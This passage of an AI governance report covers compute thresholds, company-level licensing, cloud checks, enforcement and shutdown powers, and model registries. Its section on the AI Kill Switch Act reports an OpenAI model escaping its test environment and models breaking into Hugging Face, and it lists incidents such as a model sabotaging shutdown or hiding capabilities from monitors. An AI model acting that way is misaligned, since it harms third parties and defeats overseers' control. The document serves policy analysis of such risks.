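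Training compute is still a good guide to which models are the most capable, but a poor one to what smaller models can do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Across all models, compute explained about a third of the differences in scores on the broad test MMLU-Pro. It explained 77 percent of performance for the top model at the start of the period and 88 percent for the top model at the end.

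Efficiency matters much more behind the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company could train two models that differed more than 40-fold in efficiency. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 operations to 2.5 × 10^21. A compute threshold is therefore likely to cover the first model with a dangerous ability but not later models that acquire it with less compute. If that ability is helping someone make a biological weapon, the later models could be just as harmful.

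The link between training compute and capability has also weakened at the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but probably used less training compute, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI attributed this to better post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. In its example, $2 million of the new post-training and $20 million of earlier training could match a model whose earlier training cost $200 million. Epoch AI expected the old trend to return once OpenAI learned to scale up the new post-training.

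A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports about 20 known models above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and none known above 10^26. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If legislators don't update a threshold, it may eventually cover many large but unremarkable models while still missing small, capable ones. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure itself, and California's SB 53 requires a reassessment every year, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

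OpenAI's total spending was a steadier basis for licensing than the size of its final training run. Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. A rule based on spending would have covered OpenAI in both years.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend roughly this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would apply the law to large AI developers, whatever models those developers build. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

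Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is becoming too hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model keep learning after release. Legislators would have to decide how much of that computing to count, and two states might decide differently. A rule based on dangerous capabilities instead would give developers a reason not to look for them.

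Some risks also have little to do with any particular model, such as a company failing to protect an important algorithm or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. The comparison with banks works well for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, but less well for open weights, which the developer cannot recall.

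A government can regulate companies without licensing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether covered companies should only publish information or face oversight as strict as a nuclear plant's. Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, rejects licensing in favor of lawsuits and published safety frameworks. A more recent proposal in Lawfare would require every frontier developer to follow the rules of a government-supervised industry body. The executive branch was considering such a body in 2026.

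The main weakness of this approach is that it can miss new entrants. The sample wording includes planned spending, so it would cover a rich newcomer in its first year. But a newcomer with low costs could train a model above 10^26 operations and still be exempt, much as it could escape most duties under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The high threshold would exempt reckless startups as well as harmless ones.

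Ball and Ramakrishnan recognize that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate those models. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. If Congress lowered the spending threshold instead, a company license would create a different difficulty for newcomers, because officials could examine how an established developer had handled earlier models but would have only a new company's plans to review.

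### What cloud providers can see

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which could check on them for the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States require providers to identify customers who use large amounts of advanced computing. The government could then make providers report high-risk customers and refuse to serve some of them.

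Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what providers can observe. They already know who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long, because they need this information for billing. They can probably also tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving an existing one to users. Suppose a customer uses 40,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The provider can estimate the total as

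40,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

If training runs above 10^26 operations require a license, the computing provider could ask to see it before supplying the chips. But the provider's records would not show whether the resulting model can design a virus or will follow its developer's instructions. To find that out, the provider would have to inspect the customer's code and data, which would raise privacy and trade-secret problems. It would also need the skills of an AI evaluator.

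Providers also can't independently check themselves. Google and Meta have their own data centers, so Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to computing that a company supplies internally. That would close the legal gap, but officials would have to inspect those companies directly because no outside supplier would be monitoring them.

US proposals for customer checks have mostly concerned foreigners. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when a foreign person might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). A copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* archived in March 2025 still listed the rule as unfinished.

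In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to advanced chips, according to Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress in July. Another bill, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Neither bill targets American companies that train models without a license.

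Some computing power would escape any such check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole involving AI chips (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The large legal market is also hard to supervise. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A license for every large data center would therefore cover many operators whose customers never train a frontier model.

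### Six hard cases

A company can put millions of questions to a frontier model and train a small model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability while staying below the compute threshold, and the data center's operator sees only an ordinary job. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the law account for a compute saving of up to ten times when a developer reuses another model, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could count as 2 × 10^26.

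*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) and the European Commission both favor counting the large model's own compute. Counting all of it could put even a student's hobby project above 10^26, so the rule would need some exemption for small projects. In either case, the regulator has to know that distillation took place. The large model's developer is best placed to notice because it receives the questions. A company license could require it to watch for mass copying. Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the bill would have the government write guidance on foreign campaigns of this kind.

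Fine-tuning an open-weight model is harder to control. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning measurably improves a model's general performance once it uses about 14 percent as much compute as the original training. They would count fine-tuning compute toward the threshold if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. If a company took a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, or 22 percent of the original, the total would pass a threshold of 10^26.

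Most fine-tuning needs less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A compute threshold low enough to cover someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards would also cover thousands of hobbyists. Ball's draft statute treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as its developer, but few of them would reach the statute's $1 billion threshold for safety frameworks. The best time to act is before the weights are public, when an official licensing the original model can test how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

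A model can also perform better after training if it uses more computation on each answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did this, and its small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation at run time can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26. The extra computation could be too expensive for a service with millions of users, but a criminal who needs only a few good answers might be able to afford it.

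Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU threshold, Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging rules all ignored computation at run time. To address this, an official licensing a model could test it with as much computation as a determined attacker could afford. A data center operator would see heavy use but might not know why. A company license could limit how much computation the developer sells to each customer, unless the weights are public.

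If the customer with 40,000 chips divided the work equally between two cloud companies, each would see about 6 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that customers might also spread work across accounts or clusters. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard format so that a regulator can add up a customer's computing across companies, but that works only if every provider takes part.

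Dividing a run may also be getting easier. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, needs fewer exchanges between machines. A model license would cover the whole run wherever it took place, if the regulator had authority over the developer and the developer told the truth. A company license needs ownership rules, and Ball's draft adds together the spending of companies linked by a stake of 25 percent or more. Two unrelated companies in different countries could still avoid the license requirement if each did half the work.

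A license to release a model would not cover a developer that keeps the model private and uses it for research. The data center's operator might see the model running constantly without knowing that it was helping to design its successor. If the successor were much more efficient, its training might also fall below the compute threshold. A company license fits this case best, because its conditions can apply to all of a developer's internal work without anyone having to decide which models are covered.

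None of the three licenses is a lasting answer to algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. At the fastest rate, it would take about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would eventually have to monitor small clusters all over the world.

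The estimates vary widely, partly because they depend on the models compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated annual gains of 4 to 20 times for different generations of Meta's Llama models. Researchers also need computing power to discover better algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, so restricting it might slow these gains.

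### What each proposal would license

The strongest design would combine all three. Data center checks can find undeclared training runs, and a company license can cover security and internal use, but officials still have to examine a particular model to judge whether it is safe to release. Most proposals focus on the model. The table also includes proposals that would not require a license, because their duties apply to the same three things.

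| Proposal | Developer | Model | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (2023) | – | License to develop and release | – |
| Marcus (2023) | – | License for wide release | – |
| Microsoft (2023) | – | License to train and release | License for data centers |
| Bengio (2023) | License for people and organizations | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute (2023) | – | License to release | Registration of large clusters |
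| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | – | Licenses to train and release | – |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | License | Registration | – |
| Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) | – | License for each high-risk use | – |
| New York's A8195 (2023) | – | License for high-risk systems | – |
| Center for AI Policy (2024) | – | Permits to train, hold weights and release | Permit for each hardware cluster |
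| Romney framework (2024) | – | License to release | – |
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | – | Approval to train and release | – |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | – | Licenses to train and for major new applications | License for large data centers |
| Romney's bill (2024) | – | No license; power to block release | – |
| Center for AI Policy (2025) | Spending threshold | Permit to release | – |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) | Spending threshold; license left open | – | – |
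| Chip-based licenses (2025) | – | – | License in the chip for large runs |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | – | No license; mandatory testing | – |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable (2026) | – | License for foreign access | – |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (2026) | No license; duties by size, with licensed auditors | Transparency reports | – |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (2026) | Charter | Plan before training, approval before release | – |
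| SAFE AI Act (2026) | No license; evaluators inside companies | Testing and power to block | – |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | – | License to release | – |

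## Suspending and revoking a license, and penalties for acting without one

An agency that issues licenses needs the power to revoke them, because a developer may break the conditions or a model may turn out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. It also needs a penalty for companies that never apply. Most AI licensing proposals describe these powers in less detail than the application process, and some of the most precise powers to stop a model are in bills that don't require a license.

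### Notice, hearings and emergencies

Before an agency suspends or revokes a license, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to give the license holder written notice of the facts that might justify doing so, and then a chance to comply. If an AI regulator found that users could easily get around a model's safeguards, the developer could keep its license by fixing the safeguards.

The agency can skip this second chance if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A model that helps people attack power stations would surely justify doing so. But the holder may still have a right to a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but held that he was entitled to a prompt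 one afterward. Congress could therefore probably let officials take a model offline before the developer can object, as long as a hearing followed promptly.

The Act also protects license holders during renewal. If a company applies on time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the old license stays valid until the agency decides. Agency delay therefore helps existing holders, although it hurts new applicants. Some of the chip-based designs rely on licenses that expire automatically, so Congress might have to exempt them from this rule.

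### How nuclear and drug regulators use these powers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down immediately and hold a hearing later. In March 1979 it closed five plants because engineers had used a faulty computer program to calculate whether the pipes would survive an earthquake. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had slept on duty. The first reactor there restarted about two years later. The commission fined the owner $1.25 million but did not revoke the license of Peach Bottom or of any of the five plants closed in 1979.

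The commission has revoked licenses held by smaller users of radioactive material, but it appears never to have revoked a commercial power plant's operating license as a punishment. A shutdown order is usually enough, because an idle plant loses money every day. Revocation would also leave behind a site full of radioactive fuel that someone would have to look after. Likewise, an AI developer that lost its license would still have the model's weights.

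Even a temporary shutdown can be hard to order when the evidence is incomplete. In late 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed dangerous cracks. The owner wanted to run until a planned outage in the spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

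The FDA can be even slower when a company resists, since the agency must normally offer a hearing before it withdraws approval. In October 2020 its drug center proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, after a large trial found no benefit. The hearing took place two years later, and the drug stayed on sale until the final decision in April 2023. If revoking an AI license also took 30 months, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the agency finished.

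The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval without a prior hearing if the drug is an imminent hazard. The secretary appears to have used this power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin, and even then doctors had about three months to move patients to other treatments.

The FDA has more influence than these formal cases suggest. Manufacturers withdraw most dangerous drugs themselves, either by giving in to the FDA or by acting before it does, as the maker of Vioxx did. An AI developer that expected to lose its case and get bad publicity might also withdraw a model before a regulator revoked the license.

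### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The bill would require companies to be able to turn their models off, but they would not need permission to train or release them.

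The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent. At the earlier estimate of $1.7 million for 10^24 operations, $100 million would pay for about 6 × 10^25 operations, and that number will grow as computing gets cheaper. The bill covers a system only if the company also offers it to others through an API or a similar service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

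A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend one account or pattern of use. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists throttling, or slowing a system down, as a required capability. Under the bill itself, DHS must only consider requiring throttling and other milder measures, such as disabling a single capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

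DHS could order any proportionate action once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of incident:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
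- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, and warn users. DHS would then check that it had complied, inspecting the site if necessary.

If DHS orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, but the model stays off in the meantime. If the company asks on Wednesday, DHS has until the following Monday to reply, and if it doesn't reply, the request is denied. The company has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. It could lose a week of business before anyone outside the executive branch looked at the evidence, and more if the court didn't pause the order.

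That speed is reasonable for a model resisting shutdown. It is harder to justify for the fourth kind of incident, since ordinary chatbots often pursue goals slightly different from those their developers intended. The requirement that the action be proportionate should rule out a shutdown in trivial cases, but DHS itself would make the initial judgment.

In other ways the bill is too narrow. DHS must find that an incident "has occurred", so it could not order a shutdown merely because tests suggested that a model would help start an epidemic. Read literally, the revenue test might also exempt a new model because it earned nothing the year before. DHS could correct this when it updates the definitions.

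The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills. DHS could reply that the test stopped being structured once the models reached another company's computers. But one of those models was unreleased, and a company's duties under the bill apply to systems it offers to others.

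Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the bill closes a gap, because no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. He is right that any other order depends on being able to shut a system down. A licensing agency could make a tested shutdown system a condition of every license.

### Who could stop a model, and on what grounds

The table compares the main enforcement powers, including those in bills that would not require a license. A dash means that the bill or published descriptions of it leave the point open.

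| Proposal | Who can act | On what finding | How fast | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's model bill (2024) | New AI administration | A permit problem or an AI emergency | – | Appeals board, then court | Crime to train without a permit |
| Romney's bill (2024) | Head of a Commerce office | The developer has not reduced the risks enough | Review of up to 90 days | Second review, or the Secretary of Commerce | Up to 10 years in prison |
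| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Secretary of Energy, but only through requests | The developer won't take part or hand over material | Immediate ban on deployment | None stated | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Immediately | Reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
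| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Immediately if necessary | Expedited hearing, then federal court | Up to $10 million per violation per day; willful violations are crimes |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | New AI department | A violation of the ban or pause | – | – | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger | Emergency orders soon after enactment | – | Civil penalties |
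| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | New Commerce regulator | No approval, or a dangerous model | Release waits for approval | – | – |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most carefully limited emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so together they could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to end it. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, whereas a license applicant usually has to prove its own case.

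The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June export controls, which Commerce based on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Like Anthropic's later draft, the July bill sets a high bar for an order, because the risk must be "present or impending". The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report several kinds of incident that cause no harm, but officials could act only on large events. Commerce might learn that someone had stolen a model but be unable to restrict it until the department could show that a disaster was close.

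The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill listed emergency powers separately from permits, which makes sense because a dangerous developer may not have a permit to suspend. Neil Chilson and Jason Green-Lowe disagreed about how long those powers would last. The length matters because an agency uses emergency powers before anyone has tested its evidence, so a long emergency could replace the ordinary permit system.

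The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect well before the rest of the bill, but Hashim and colleagues do not say whether emergency orders would expire or how a developer could appeal them.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. A company that is three days late with one document would face the same $3 million minimum as one that releases a dangerous model and joins the program three days later. The bill doesn't specify who would impose the fine or whether the company would first get a hearing. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act sets maximum fines, requires a hearing before DHS imposes one, and excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days.

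Fines may not persuade a large company to obey. If a model earns more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, its developer could lose less by paying the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine than by switching the model off. The Attorney General could ask a court to order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties would give executives a more personal reason to comply.

Sanders and Casar propose the harshest punishments. Individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors' summary does not define this phrase, which usually means dissolving a company or banning it from its industry. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas DHS would require a company to preserve a model's weights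 for investigation.

A long prison sentence makes sense for someone who deliberately builds a banned system. It could be counterproductive when an engineer discovers halfway through a training run that a model is far more capable than expected, because the engineer has a reason to keep quiet if reporting the discovery might lead to prison. Congress could protect people who stop and report promptly. The AI Kill Switch Act offers a little of this protection by requiring DHS to consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine.

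### What revocation could achieve

A regulator has the most control over a model that the developer runs on its own computers for paying customers. The developer can cut everyone off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but the developer would still have the weights. A revocation would have to cover models derived from the original, because otherwise the developer could fine-tune the model slightly and present it as a new one.

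People outside a company cannot easily tell whether it has turned off an internal model. Inspectors would need access to usage records and the data center. The emergency orders in July's FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* questions how well the bill sets up the office that would carry it out. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would go furthest, because it requires a separate permit to possess a model's weights. Officials could revoke that permit to make keeping the model illegal, though they might want a secure copy for evidence.

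Revoking a license does very little to restrict access to a model once its weights are public. The developer would have to stop hosting the model, and large websites might remove their copies, which would keep it from some casual users and law-abiding companies. Revocation might also do some harm if it stopped the developer from publishing security fixes.

It's also unclear how daily fines would apply to open weights. Publishing them counts as deployment under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which sets a fine for each day of the violation. If the violation ends when the developer takes the weights down, the fine could be small compared with the damage. If it continues while copies are in circulation, the developer would keep owing fines even though it could not stop others from sharing them.

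Suspending a license is hardest when hospitals or utilities depend on the model. Suppose a model has a flaw that gives attackers a 0.5 percent chance each day of causing a disaster that would kill 200 people, or one expected death a day. An immediate shutdown would disrupt hospitals and lead to 10 deaths, while three days' warning would let them switch to other systems and reduce that number to one. Waiting would be better, with about four expected deaths instead of 10. If the daily chance of disaster were 5 percent, waiting would lead to about 31 expected deaths, and officials should shut the model down immediately.

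Real officials would not have such exact numbers. The AI Kill Switch Act at least directs DHS, when it writes its rules, to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The earlier version might have the same flaw, so a hospital would be safer with a tested alternative from another developer.

### Whether developers would believe the threat

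The more people depend on a model, the less likely officials are to revoke its license. Graham told the Senate in 2023 that the threat of going out of business would encourage companies to behave. That threat may work on a startup with few customers, but a company whose model runs in thousands of hospitals can reasonably expect the government to find another solution, much as a large bank expects a rescue.

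Officials also risk destroying a company by mistake. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its licenses to audit public companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over its work for the energy company Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its business. If the government dissolved an AI developer, it would need someone to secure the developer's model weights and help customers move to other systems.

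The usual answer is to give the agency milder penalties it can use often. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a pyramid that begins with persuasion and rises through warnings, fines and criminal penalties to suspension and, at the top, revocation. They argued that an agency with only drastic powers will rarely use them, so companies learn to ignore it.

An AI regulator could start by requiring more tests, then limit how fast the model runs or disable the dangerous capability, and suspend the license only if those measures failed. It could be more lenient with a developer that reported a problem early. Escalating in steps would suit a gradual decline in a company's security, but it would be far too slow for a model that was already attacking other computers, so the regulator would also need the power to order an immediate shutdown.

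Companies may also treat small fines as a cost of doing business, a problem Malgieri and Pasquale identified. Congress could set fines as a share of revenue and increase them each time a company repeats a violation. It could also require customers in critical fields to keep a working backup. A shutdown would then do less harm, so developers would find it easier to believe that officials would order one.

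An agency could also let a developer keep serving its current model but refuse to license the next one. Hospitals and other users wouldn't depend on the new model yet, so officials would have much less reason to back down, and a developer in a close race could lose a great deal from a delay of a few months. But the current model would stay in use, so this penalty could punish poor security or late reports but wouldn't fix a model that is already dangerous.

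## Registration, notification and early government access as lighter alternatives

Officials can revoke a license or order a shutdown only if they know that a model exists and who controls it. In July 2023, while the Senate was discussing licensing, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments should begin by collecting this information. Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI since 2018. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

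### A national registry of large models

Under one proposal, a developer would have to register any model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4 and confidentially disclose its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government. The developer would keep the model itself, so a hacker who broke into the registry could not steal it.

Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. A hospital buying an AI service, for example, could ask the developer for proof of registration. A developer that failed to register would therefore lose customers as well as risk a penalty.

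A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information could lose its registration. Nobody could then lawfully use the model, so de-registration would have much the same effect as revoking a license. The plan is still registration rather than licensing, because a developer could register even a dangerous model by filing honest and complete information.

Hadfield and colleagues wanted a registry before any licensing because only the companies knew what their models could do, which left legislators little basis for writing requirements. Running the registry would give civil servants some expertise. It would also show which developers were trying to avoid filling in even a simple form. Congress could later require licenses where it saw a need, such as for models that help manage the power grid.

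The registry would be less useful for telling careful developers from reckless ones. A company can accurately describe a dangerous model, and the companies closest to building one are mostly well known and would probably register on time.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also worked on, proposes a more detailed design. Developers would register a model before deployment and check the entry twice a year. The entry would include details such as training compute, security measures and test results. Developers that did not comply could be fined a percentage of their annual revenue.

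McKernon and colleagues opposed making a license part of the registry. They thought safety tests and security standards were too immature, so officials would be enforcing requirements whose effects nobody understood. They also denied that the registry was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they listed licensing, compulsory off switches and pauses in development among the measures it could support. Opponents of licensing have some reason to be wary of a registry, since it would make all of these measures easier to enforce, whatever its designers intended.

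### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden imposed a narrower reporting requirement in an October 2023 executive order, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, their protection against theft, who owned the model's weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave, but they did not have to wait for a response.

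McKernon and colleagues found that no model met the main threshold in September 2024, although companies also had to report planned runs. That month the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which probably passed the main threshold. The reporting duty therefore ended just as developers were beginning to train models large enough for it to matter. A statutory duty would have been harder to remove because Congress would have had to repeal it.

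### The EU's notification rule

The European Union put its notification duty in a statute, the AI Act, and set a lower threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

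Developers plan their computing in advance, so they usually know before training ends whether they must notify the Commission. A company planning the run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations described at the start would have to notify it but would not need permission to continue. The company could argue that its model did not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission would decide whether to accept the argument.

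A developer of a model with systemic risk has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. CSIS notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk. That could cover a distilled model that falls below a compute threshold, provided the Commission finds out about it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

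The EU therefore combines notification with a power to block, and a developer may release its model unless the Commission acts.

### Filings in California, New York and Illinois

US state laws require more disclosure than Biden's order did, but much of it goes to the public. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a transparency report covering matters such as its intended uses and risk assessments. The developer can publish the report on the day it releases the model, which leaves officials no time to read it first.

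Developers must also report serious safety incidents. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations.

New York and Illinois come closest to a registry, because they require large developers to file information about their ownership and business with the state and keep it up to date. These filings identify companies, whereas Hadfield and colleagues wanted a record of each model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a public federal registry of large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

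California also requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. This gives officials some information about models the public has never seen. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. Its governor signed the law in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

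But none of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. A company could disclose that its model might help someone attack a water system, describe its safeguards accurately, and release the model the same day.

### China's filing system

China has a much larger filing system, which often works like a license. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to file with the cyberspace authorities. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reported another 48 in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counted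 72 more in March and April, bringing the total to 868 by the end of April. According to the same sources, local regulators had also registered 530 applications, mostly products built on a model that someone else had already filed.

Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found that filing under China's algorithm rules works as approval before a product goes on the market, although some of the rules look like notification on paper. McKernon and colleagues describe them as requiring a report within 10 days of publication. The provider of a large model submits its test questions, its data-labeling rules and a list of blocked keywords. It then goes through repeated consultations and tests with local officials, although no law explicitly provides for this process. Without a filing, the provider may be unable to launch, and some app stores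 require a filing number before they list a new app.

For a large public model, this filing requirement is effectively a license. The simpler registration for applications is closer to an ordinary registry because it doesn't involve the same prior review. Filing also gives officials early notice of new developers. DeepSeek first appeared on China's wider list of algorithms in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous.

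The Chinese figures show that a country can require approval and still have hundreds of AI services. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed filings. The Chinese system also addresses different dangers than most American proposals do. It covers services that could affect public opinion, so it would normally exclude a model that a company only uses internally. Officials also review lists of blocked keywords, which gives them the kind of control over speech that American critics fear from licensing.

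Regulators still have to police products after launch. Merits & Tree reported that China acted against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. The figure doesn't show how many had failed to file.

### India's two-week permission rule

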